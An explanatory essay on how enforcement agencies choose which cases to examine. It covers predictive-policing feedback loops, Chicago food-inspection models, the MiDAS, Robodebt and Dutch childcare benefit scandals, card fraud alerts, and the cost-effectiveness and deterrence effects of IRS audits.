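Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding finds in proportion to how often police visit each district. After each find, the officer draws a second ball and records the incident only if the two colors differ. Suppose both districts have a 20% crime rate and the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B. The officer expects 18 finds in A and 2 in B. Keeping 10% of A's finds and 90% of B's leaves 1.8 from each, which correctly shows the districts as equal. Police can filter the data this way without changing the forecasting software. But the method discards most of the finds in this example, and it can't help a district that nobody visits.

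### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, had already run a commercial algorithm on real police records. PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, had published its method, which borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate in area r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum covers earlier recorded incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the increase then fades at the rate ω.

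Nobody has a complete list of drug crimes, so Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and a simulated population with Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighborhoods as elsewhere. When the researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it directed police to places already overrepresented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite roughly equal drug use.

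That result came from a model reproducing a lopsided record, without any feedback. To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted areas. Because the 20% was an assumption, the test shows how a feedback loop would work but doesn't measure how strong one is in practice.

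Lum answered several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where she worked. One was that people don't always use drugs at home. She replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. Another was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum said the argument she and Isaac made applied to any police records, and that they chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check.

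The Markup (2021), working with Gizmodo, later analyzed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made in actual use. It found persistent differences by race and income between the neighborhoods the software targeted and those it did not. The company has defended its algorithm by saying that it uses no data on race, but the Oakland simulation used none either. The differences are consistent with a feedback loop, but they could also arise if the software only reproduced patterns in its original data.

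### Restaurant inspections in Chicago

Chicago's health department inspects more than 15,000 food businesses, most of them twice a year. In 2015 it introduced a model to help decide which to visit first. The model predicts whether an inspector will cite a business for at least one of 14 critical violations, such as unsafe food temperatures. In the city's simulation, the model's schedule reached businesses with critical violations about seven days earlier on average.

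In *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) found that the model's most influential inputs described the inspector who had made the previous visit. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, some of which found critical violations far more often than others.

| Inspector group | Hit rate | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|
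| Purple | 40.6% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 26.5% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 13.6% | 0.202 |
| Green | 9.5% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 5.8% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 2.4% | −1.306 |

In this type of model, a weight of w multiplies the odds of a violation by eʷ. A restaurant's predicted odds are therefore about 17 times as high if its last inspector was purple rather than brown. A critical violation at the last inspection multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A restaurant with a predicted risk of 5% after a brown inspector's visit would have a risk of about 48% after a purple inspector's.

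Purple inspectors may be stricter, or they may cover riskier restaurants. Studies elsewhere support the first explanation. One study of 167,574 inspections in Tennessee found large differences among inspectors. In the Chicago test data, 43 of the 99 businesses that purple inspectors had last visited received a critical citation, about three times the usual rate. The input therefore helps to predict citations, but it may be of little use for judging how safe the food is if strict inspectors tend to return to the same businesses.

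Selective labels are a minor problem here, because the city eventually inspects every business and the model changes only the order. Kannan and colleagues note that this lowers the risk of a feedback loop, though inspectors might be stricter with businesses that appear early in their schedules. The main limit on the model is the quality of its labels, which partly reflect how strict each inspector was. They recommend removing the inspector groups from the model. That would stop it from penalizing a restaurant directly for its last inspector, but the citations used for training would still reflect differences in strictness.

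### When victims and outsiders report problems

Police also learn about crime from victims and witnesses, whose calls don't depend on where an officer is. In principle, these reports could break the feedback loop.

The urn model supports this objection more than Ensign and colleagues suggest. They stress that reports reduce the error without eliminating it. But if reported and discovered incidents carry equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, their formula puts B's final share at 53.6% in the example with rates of 10% and 11%. The correct share is 52.4%, and without reports B would eventually get everything. For Oakland's two busiest areas, the formula gives the busier one 59.9% instead of the correct 56.7%. In the researchers' simulations of PredPol itself, however, the system still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

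The assumption that reports reflect true rates is weak. Lum and Isaac point out that people's willingness to call the police varies with their community's trust in the police. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it. Restaurant complaints can also be skewed. Kannan and colleagues cite research in which residents were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. Chicago left inspections prompted by complaints out of its training data to avoid such biases.

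Outside information can still be useful. Chicago also tried FINDER, a system that flags restaurants when Google users who have been there later search for symptoms of food poisoning. From November 2016 to March 2017, 52.3% of inspections prompted by FINDER found violations, compared with 22.7% of routine ones. But FINDER prompted only 132 inspections, which found about 69 businesses with violations, while the 9,495 routine inspections found more than 2,100. It also works only after people have become ill. Reports therefore seem to be a good supplement where victims notice the harm and leave some trace of it, but a poor one for offenses that nobody outside has reason to notice.

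### Fewer audits, less data

Staff cuts can make the shortage of data worse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to IRS officials, fewer enforcement staff will mean fewer audits, and so less data on how audits turn out. The agency may then be unable to train new models reliably or to retrain old ones when necessary, for example after a new tax law changes how people comply. The officials said weaker models could make it harder to collect revenue and to reduce the number of audits that end with no change.

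This is a forecast by officials, and GAO does not estimate how many audits a reliable model needs. More ordinary audits would help the IRS update its models for the kinds of return it already selects, but would add little about the kinds it rarely examines. The IRS needs random audits to learn about those, and it has cut back on random audits too.

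## The view that organizations reward the wrong count: fraud detection

An agency could choose a sensible target, collect good random data and still chase easy cases because of how its performance is judged. If ministers, auditors or shareholders judge a fraud unit by the cases it flags, the debts it raises or the money it "protects," its managers have a reason to buy software that raises that number and to keep that software despite complaints. A better target would correct a designer's mistake, but an organization that gains from the old count may be slow to adopt the new target or may find another way to raise the count.

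The classic account is Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), whose title Mullainathan and Obermeyer adapted. One of Kerr's examples was an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint, and it also tracked how fast staff paid. Customers complain when they are underpaid but seldom when they are overpaid, so new employees soon learned to pay any claim they were unsure about. Fraud units can make the opposite error, especially if the people they wrongly accuse have trouble getting a complaint heard.

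### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) turned this kind of story into a mathematical model. Its main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure either. The model applies equally well to fraud investigators.

Suppose the investigator spends t₁ hours a week producing findings of fraud, which the employer can count, and t₂ hours checking that they are right, which it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of findings. The work costs the investigator C(t₁, t₂) in effort and tedium, so the investigator picks the hours that maximize αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂). At the best choice, one more hour of either task costs exactly what it pays:

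C₁ = α and C₂ = 0,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more time on each task. If the employer raises the bonus slightly, both conditions must still hold, so

C₁₁ dt₁ + C₁₂ dt₂ = dα

C₁₂ dt₁ + C₂₂ dt₂ = 0.

Solving these two equations gives

dt₁/dα = C₂₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

In the model, each extra hour of effort is harder than the last, so C₂₂ and the denominator are positive. C₁₂ is positive if time spent on one task makes time on the other more tiring, as it does when both must fit into the same week. In that case, a bigger bonus produces more findings and less checking.

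Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, without a bonus. Suppose the investigator would spend 20 hours on each task for the fixed wage alone, and C = ½(t₁ − 20)² + ½(t₂ − 20)² + ½(t₁ − 20)(t₂ − 20). Then t₁ = 20 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 20 − 2α/3. With a bonus of 15, the investigator spends 40 hours on findings and 10 on checking. With a bonus of 30, the investigator spends 60 hours on findings and none on checking.

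The best bonus in the model is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour of each task is worth to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. In the example, C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½. The best bonus is therefore zero if an hour of checking is worth twice as much as an hour of findings, even if the employer can count findings perfectly.

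In a more extreme version, an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, and the job is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best, because any bonus draws all the worker's attention to the measured task. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A fraud office could follow that advice by assigning the checking to people with no stake in the number of findings.

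The model describes how one worker responds to pay, though, and public investigators seldom earn commission. Applying it to a whole agency requires some evidence that the people in charge gained from the count. A rival explanation is that they sincerely believed in a bad method.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It ran on fixed rules that the agency had written, known as logic trees. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, described how the process worked:

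1. The software compared the wages that employers had reported with claimants' eligibility for benefits and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came in time, the software recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
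4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant didn't pay, the agency could take tax refunds and then wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no programming that could establish it. Staff handled some cases themselves but applied the same rules.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the case, collected benefits until June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case over how she had left an earlier job, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she didn't answer. A year later the agency charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo was partly at fault, since she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but ignoring an email is poor evidence that she had lied the year before.

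The court record also contains some direct evidence about what the agency wanted. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, advised it to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination." The firm suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that an overpayment was a mistake. It proposed requiring examiners to get a manager's approval if they disagreed with the software's recommendation, which would have made it easier to agree. But CSG also recommended clearer forms and a human review of each decision. The agency's new form left out the clarifications and no longer warned people that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

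The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off MiDAS's automatic decisions in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that 93% of the cases the state re-examined first had been wrongly flagged. The agency published its complete review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

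| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases, and more than $20.8 million in refunds. The lower rate in the second row suggests that human review helped. But the software may also have referred a different kind of case to investigators, so the 41-point gap isn't a reliable measure of how much the review helped.

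The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings it reviewed, but by its own account most of the people in the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to, without meaning to commit fraud. If so, roughly two-thirds or more of the reviewed cases involved an overpayment. MiDAS was therefore mediocre at detecting overpayments and terrible at detecting fraud, and the agency attached the heavy penalties to fraud findings.

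The agency also made errors by spreading quarterly wages evenly across weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and truthfully claims benefits for the remaining seven. The employer reports $6,000 for the quarter, which averages about $462 a week over 13 weeks, so the person appears to have hidden earnings in all seven weeks of unemployment. This method will flag almost anyone who works for part of a quarter and claims benefits for the rest, which is normal for unemployed people.

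Averaging of this kind accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim batch of 14,454 cases that staff had helped to decide, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In another 7.5%, the agency received the relevant information only after it had made its decision. But the review reversed findings based on averaged wages by default if the employer didn't supply a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of those reversals may have cleared people who really had worked while claiming benefits.

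*Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a briefing for the state legislature, covers the account that receives Michigan's fraud penalties, along with penalties and interest from employers. The account took in $13.1 million in fiscal 2010 and $61.0 million in fiscal 2016. More than half of the increase came after Michigan began using MiDAS, but nobody knows how much of it came from people wrongly accused.

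The agency itself spent little of this money. In fiscal 2017 it used $1.2 million from the account for administration, while $25.9 million went to a job-training program and $10 million to the state's general budget. Lawmakers widened the permitted uses in 2015, after the revenue had started to grow, so the prospect of paying for training programs can't explain why the state built MiDAS, though it may have made the revenue harder to give up. The consultant's advice clearly shows pressure to find more fraud, but a plan to profit from false findings is not well documented.

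### When a missing reply counts as a hit

A rule that treats silence as guilt can produce a high hit rate with very little investigation. If a share s of the people an office writes to don't reply, and a share v of those who do reply turn out to have broken the rules, then

recorded hit rate = s + (1 − s)v.

Suppose 20 of every 100 people who receive a letter have broken the rules, and they are as likely to reply as anyone else. If 40 people don't answer, the office records 40 hits by default and 12 from the replies, for a hit rate of 52%. If it switches to a more confusing letter and 70 people don't answer, the hit rate rises to 76%, even though hits based on evidence from replies fall from 12 to 6. An employee who rewrote the letter in plain language would appear to have made the program worse, because more people would reply and the hit rate would fall.

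People often have innocent reasons for not replying. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* lists several from an Australian debt program: some recipients had moved, some no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to check their online inbox, and others couldn't respond because of disability or distress. A model trained on these records would get better at finding such people. Its labels would have the same weakness as Chicago's restaurant citations, which partly depended on how strict the inspector was.

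The US tax audits described earlier have this problem too. In one study of EITC mail audits, up to 75% found noncompliance because the taxpayer's reply was missing or insufficient, or because the letter couldn't be delivered. Many of these audits take place before the IRS sends the refund, a practice Black and colleagues note is called "revenue protection." The IRS then has nothing to collect, and if the claimant never answers, it keeps the money and can record it as protected.

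The 75% figure does not show that most of these claimants were eligible. Someone who invented a child has good reason not to reply, and an agency can't pay every undocumented claim. Refusing an unproven claim is also much milder than calling it fraud and adding a penalty of four times its value. But the audit results can't show how many of the non-repliers were eligible. An office could find out by tracing a random sample of them, by phone or in person. In the meantime, it could report its hit rate with and without the non-repliers.

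### Robodebt and the promise of savings

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income as Michigan did, but over a longer period. The Department of Human Services compared the income that people had declared while on benefits with tax records, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on averaging, which treated a person's yearly income as if it had arrived in equal amounts every two weeks. If a student earned A$26,000 in half a year of full-time work and then nothing during half a year on benefits, the calculation would put A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student truthfully declared none.

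The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof by making recipients show that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips or bank statements that were years old.

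Robodebt's managers had promised savings, and the government adopted the scheme as a budget measure. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that it was meant to cover more than 850,000 possible overpayments and collect over A$1 billion. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued to raise debts by averaging alone until November 2019.

The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later worked out what the scheme had actually achieved. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out its main figures the day the report came out, according to Shorten's transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

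| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully raised, against about 526,000 people | A$1.76 billion |
| Estimated savings | A$406 million |
| Estimated cost of running, suspending and unwinding the scheme | A$971 million |
| Net cost | A$565 million |

By the Commission's accounting, the scheme lost money, even before any allowance for the distress it caused or the suicides that the Commission linked to it. It would have looked like a success worth A$1.76 billion to anyone who judged it by debts raised. The loss grew in June 2026, when the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). Legal and administrative costs could bring the new settlement to A$548.5 million and the scheme's net cost to about A$1.1 billion. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government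 at more than A$2.4 billion, which presumably includes refunded and canceled debts.

The evidence that a count drove the decisions is stronger here than in Michigan. The Commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how far officials would go to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings." It also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Rewarding the wrong number can explain why officials liked the scheme at the start, but it doesn't fully explain why they defended it for three years after the errors became public.

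Two of the Commission's 57 recommendations directly address the count. An agency that proposes a compliance program as a budget measure should document the assumptions and data behind the promised savings and give them to the finance department to test. It would have cost little to obtain the real payslips for a few hundred of the averaged cases, and this would have shown how many of the debts existed.

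### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks afterward whether parents qualified. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority had found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

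The model selected whom staff examined, but much of the damage came from the authority's all-or-nothing approach to repayment. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove payment of a €500 personal contribution, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. In an agency that counts money reclaimed, an auditor would then earn as much credit for finding a missing receipt as for finding a claim for a child who doesn't exist, and missing receipts are much easier to find.

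Amnesty also reported that the authority had a direct financial incentive, because its fraud work was supposed to recover enough money to cover its own costs. This is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's bonus than anything in the Michigan record. But courts and ministers share the blame. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, so officials could honestly believe they had no choice.

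A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. This count doesn't give an error rate like Michigan's, because it comes from parents who applied for redress and not from a review of every case.

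### Benefit-fraud models in Europe now

European governments have continued to automate the search for benefit fraud, with more legal limits than the Dutch government faced. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on data quality and human oversight. The Act also classes credit scoring as high-risk, but not financial-fraud detection. In France, 15 organizations led by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the highest administrative court in October 2024 to stop the family benefits fund from scoring recipients. Amsterdam designed a model for welfare applications with fairness in mind, but abandoned it after a pilot.

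Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the benefits department require banks to identify recipients' accounts that appear to break eligibility rules, such as the limit on savings. The government has said that officials, not software, will decide what to do about each flagged account, which removes the worst feature of MiDAS. But it promoted the law by estimating that it would save £1.5 billion over five years. Such an estimate can be sound, but it also gives managers a figure to reach, as Robodebt's projection did, and nobody has set a matching figure for wrongly flagged accounts.

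### Card fraud and the top hundred alerts

Banks that look for stolen payment cards work under commercial pressure, and they too have a convenient count. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its investigators have time to check 100. Software scores every payment and sends the 100 with the highest scores to the investigators, who call the cardholders and label each payment as fraudulent or genuine within hours. The bank learns about most other frauds only when cardholders notice a strange charge, perhaps weeks later, and it treats a payment that nobody disputes as genuine.

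The obvious score for the software is its hit rate, known in this field as alert precision. If 80 of the 100 alerts are fraudulent, precision is 80%, but the investigators have caught only 4% of the day's frauds. Precision can also rise because the model flags the same stolen card repeatedly. If a thief uses one card ten times, a model that flags all ten payments scores ten hits, though one would have been enough to block the card.

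Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied these conditions in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), using more than 75 million payments made over three years. The quick labels from investigators were few and came only from payments that an earlier model had ranked as suspicious. The late labels were far more numerous but older, which matters because fraudsters change their methods. They found that alerts became more precise when they trained a separate model on each kind of label and combined the scores, because pooling the data let the late labels outweigh the investigators' recent ones. This helps a team that can check only 100 payments. It makes the count a better guide to the next day's alerts but reveals little about the frauds lower down the list.

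Still, card fraud detection has produced nothing like Robodebt. One likely reason is that banks find out about their mistakes. When a bank misses fraud, customers dispute the charges, which shows the bank how much was taken. Customers whose cards are wrongly blocked call at once and may move to another bank. Managers who pursued precision alone would see fraud losses rise in the accounts. Benefit claimants can't take their claims to a rival agency, and Michigan for a time collected revenue from people it had wrongly accused.

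### What "revenue protected" counts

Defenders of automated fraud detection can point to the filters the IRS uses to detect tax returns filed with stolen identities. The filters prevented the loss of about $7 billion in 2024 and 2025, according to findings by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, reported in Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection* (2026). They act before the IRS sends a refund, because money paid to a thief is hard to get back. No office could read hundreds of millions of filings by hand, so without automatic filters the IRS would probably pay many of these claims.

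Even so, $7 billion "protected" differs from $7 billion recovered. Nobody can observe a prevented loss, so someone has to infer it from the refunds that the filters stopped. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 stopped returns, each claiming $3,000, thieves filed 600 and real taxpayers filed 400. Of those taxpayers, 250 prove their identity and eventually get their refunds, while 150 never manage to prove theirs.

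| How the office counts | Amount "protected" |
|---|---|
| Every refund it stopped | $3.0 million |
| Refunds it stopped and never paid | $2.25 million |
| Refunds claimed by thieves | $1.8 million |

Only the last amount is fraud prevented, and the office can't tell it apart from the second without finding out who the silent filers were. The last amount may be too high, because a later check might have caught some of the thieves' returns, or too low, because thieves who know about the filters may not try. None of the three amounts includes the harm to the 250 honest people who waited. Delays can be long. The IRS took an average of 20 months to resolve identity theft cases in 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the agency.

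These doubts would have to be very large for the $7 billion to count as a failure. If a third of it belonged to honest taxpayers, the filters would still have stopped more than $4.5 billion in theft. The IRS also told the inspector general that it had cut the rate at which it selected legitimate returns by 52% in 2024. This counts against the strongest version of the incentive view, which holds that an agency praised for protecting money has no reason to care whom it stops. Here an outside watchdog asked about the burden on taxpayers as well as the money. The 52% fall doesn't show how many honest people the filters still catch, but the agencies running MiDAS and Robodebt didn't have to report such a figure while those systems were in use.

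## The view that easy cases are the right ones on a limited budget

A defense of easy cases can point to the IRS's identity-theft filters, which check each return cheaply and have stopped billions of dollars in theft. Few people would want the agency to drop them to pursue a handful of difficult investigations. An inspector who spends 15 hours on one hard case gives up 15 one-hour cases, and the office usually doesn't decide how many inspectors it has. Easy cases are often the ones with the strongest evidence, so an office that picks them may accuse fewer honest people. More people also hear about 15 inspections than about one, which may deter cheating. On this view, a large problem that inspectors leave alone may cost too much to fix.

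These are separate arguments, and in the tax data they sometimes recommend different audits.

### Ranking cases by return per dollar

An office with a money budget tries to maximize the money it finds, Σ aᵢδᵢ, while keeping the total cost, Σ aᵢcᵢ, within that budget. As before, δᵢ is the money that case i would yield and cᵢ is the cost of inspecting it, but aᵢ, the share of case i that the office inspects, can now be anything from 0 to 1.

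Mathematicians call this the fractional knapsack problem because it resembles choosing the most valuable mix of goods for a bag with a weight limit. The solution is to rank the cases by δᵢ/cᵢ, the return per dollar spent, and work down the list until the money runs out.

If the office spends a dollar on a case that returns $40 per dollar while ignoring one that returns $80, moving that dollar to the second case gains $40. The office can keep moving money this way until no ignored case returns more per dollar than an inspected one. It is then inspecting the same cases it would have chosen by ranking them all by return per dollar and starting at the top.

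In an invented example, an audit by letter costs $25 and finds $2,000, while a field audit costs $1,000 and finds $40,000. The field audit finds 20 times as much but returns only $40 per dollar spent, compared with $80 for the letter. The $1,000 for one field audit would pay for 40 letters, which would find $80,000.

The rule is guaranteed to select the best cases only if the office can inspect part of a case. Suppose an office has 15 hours left and starts with a one-hour case worth $200. It then no longer has time for a 15-hour case worth $2,500, which would have been the better choice. In an agency with a million audits a year, such leftover hours hardly matter.

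### What $125 million would find

Black and colleagues applied this rule to the IRS. They estimated that the IRS spent about $125 million a year on audits from 2010 to 2014, based on their cost estimates averaged by income and type of return. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so some high earners would have to owe 41 times as much to rank equally with the cheapest cases.

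The researchers gave each model the same $125 million and compared two ways of spending it. One ranked returns by the model's prediction alone, and the other ranked them by the prediction divided by the cost of the audit.

| Model | Found, ignoring cost | No-change rate | Found, ranked by return per dollar | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | $2.3 billion | 22% | $18.8 billion | 33% |
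| Random forest, probability | $3.7 billion | 4% | $19.0 billion | 29% |
| Random forest, amount | $2.2 billion | 30% | $21.1 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | $12.0 billion | 0% | $41.0 billion | 0% |

When the limit was a number of audits, the random forest that predicted amounts found more than three times as much unpaid tax as the one that predicted probabilities. When the limit was in dollars and audit cost was ignored, it found less, because the budget went to a few expensive audits. Dividing the predictions by audit cost raised its total almost tenfold, but the resulting audits fell almost exclusively on people with lower incomes, whichever model made the predictions.

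That pattern looks much like the IRS's actual audits in 2014. Black and colleagues suggest that a tight budget and a concern for net revenue may help explain the agency's focus on low-income taxpayers, which their simulated classifiers did not fully account for.

The table supports the argument about money but undermines the one about honest people. Dividing by cost raises the probability model's no-change rate from 4% to 29%, because an audit that costs very little can be worth doing even when the person has probably done nothing wrong. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of an ordinary EITC audit at $23.09. At that price, $125 million would pay for about 5.4 million audits, almost five times the actual number. With a no-change rate of 29%, about 1.6 million of those would be audits of people whose returns were essentially accurate. An office that cares most about sparing such people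 should rank by probability and accept that it will find much less money.

### Why the two tax studies seem to disagree

Elzayn and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about expensive audits. They found that auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, 16 times as much as other EITC audits. If the agency targeted total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits, with the same number of audits, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of examining EITC returns would rise almost tenfold.

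Combining those shares with the two prices gives a rough cost for the average audit under each target:

| | Credit overclaims | Total underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per audit | about $33 | about $345 |
| Understated tax found per audit | $5,952 | $10,164 |
| Found per dollar of cost | about $178 | about $29 |

Changing the target costs about $312 more per audit and finds $4,212 more, or over $13 for each extra dollar spent. The change looks like a good investment by that measure but terrible by average return per dollar, which falls by more than 80%.

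Elzayn and colleagues hold the number of audits fixed and let the cost rise, while Black and colleagues' knapsack calculation holds the cost fixed and lets the number of audits rise. An official who can't spend more should look at the bottom row and stay with credit overclaims. A legislature willing to pay more for the same number of audits should look at the extra money found.

Black and colleagues' own figures fit this explanation. When they fixed the number of audits, the audits selected by the random forest that predicted amounts cost about $500 million, compared with $80 million for those selected by the one that predicted probabilities. The more expensive audits found $7.2 billion more, or about $17 for each extra dollar spent.

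A legislature could also spend the extra money on more audits of credit claims. Those audits would yield less than $178 per dollar, because the IRS would have to move on to less suspicious returns, but they might still yield more than $13. The comparison of the two targets can't show whether they would, since it was made at only one number of audits. In the short run, Elzayn and colleagues expect that the IRS might have to audit fewer EITC returns if it changed the target, because it has a limited supply of examiners.

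### Why Congress wanted EITC claims checked

There are also reasons to audit the EITC besides the money found. The 1997 deal in Congress traded tougher enforcement for the credit's funding, so the credit's supporters could reasonably see the audits as a condition of keeping it. An agency that dropped them to pursue hidden business income might put the program at risk.

Improper EITC payments are large enough to attract political attention. The EITC goes to about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year, according to Elzayn and colleagues. An improper-payment rate of 25% would amount to about $16 billion. Many observers blame improper payments on the complicated eligibility rules, so the figure is a poor measure of fraud.

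The law on improper payments also draws more attention to this loss than to others, because it covers only money that the government pays out. If a plumber hides $50,000 of income, most of the loss is unpaid tax, which the law doesn't cover. Unpaid tax is a much larger problem overall. Black and colleagues cite an estimate of $440 billion a year.

EITC returns account for 40% or more of individual audits, as critics often point out, but that share overstates the effort spent on them. For tax year 2014, the IRS audited about 400,000 EITC returns. At about $33 each, the cost under the credit-overclaim model, those audits would have cost about $13 million, or roughly a tenth of the $125 million. Ending all of them would pay for only about 39,000 of the more expensive kind.

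At the average yields in the table, those 39,000 audits would find about $400 million, while the 400,000 cheap ones would find about $2.4 billion. The gap is probably smaller in practice. The IRS could choose the 39,000 most promising returns, which should yield more than average. The cheap audits would also probably find less than the $5,952 per return used here, because that figure comes from full research audits of returns with suspicious credit claims. Only $5,144 of it comes from overclaimed credits, and a letter about a child would be unlikely to uncover the rest. Neither correction comes close to eliminating a sixfold gap, so on these figures the cheap audits are a sensible use of a small budget.

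### What audits return once deterrence counts

The figures so far cover only what an audit finds in the return it examines. An audit may also change what people do in later years. Economists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect on the person audited, from general deterrence, the effect on everyone else who fears an audit.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the IRS's internal accounts and audit records to estimate how much revenue audits bring in at different income levels. They found that an additional $1 spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. This contradicts the claim that cheap cases return more per dollar, at least for broad income groups.

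Boning and colleagues measured specific deterrence using the IRS's random audits, which let them separate the effect of an audit from whatever made a return look suspicious. An audit raised at least three times as much in later revenue as it did initially. If the ratio is exactly three, the initial audit accounts for about $3 of the $12 at the top and about $1.25 of the $5 at the bottom. On those figures, low-income audits would barely pay for themselves without deterrence.

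The deterrent effect was fairly consistent across incomes. It therefore makes audits of every group more valuable without doing much to change their order.

The researchers also studied the 40% cut in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. The marginal audits, the ones the IRS adds or drops as its budget changes, brought in about as much as the average audit and cost less because of economies of scale, even though one might expect the agency to drop its least productive audits first. A fixed budget does constrain the agency, but these results suggest that the government had set that budget too low if it wanted more revenue.

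But recovering more money than an audit costs is not enough to justify a bigger budget. Recovered tax moves money from the taxpayer to the government, while an audit takes up an examiner's time and inconveniences the taxpayer. Boning and colleagues therefore compared audits with other ways of raising revenue, using the marginal value of public funds. This measures how much a policy helps or harms the people it affects per dollar of its net effect on the government's budget. They found that audits reduce people's welfare less for each dollar raised.

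These returns are far lower than those in the knapsack calculation. The best practical rule in Black and colleagues' simulation finds $21.1 billion at a cost of $125 million, or about $169 per dollar spent, with audits that fall mostly on low earners. Boning and colleagues' figure of $5 per dollar covers the same tax years and includes deterrence.

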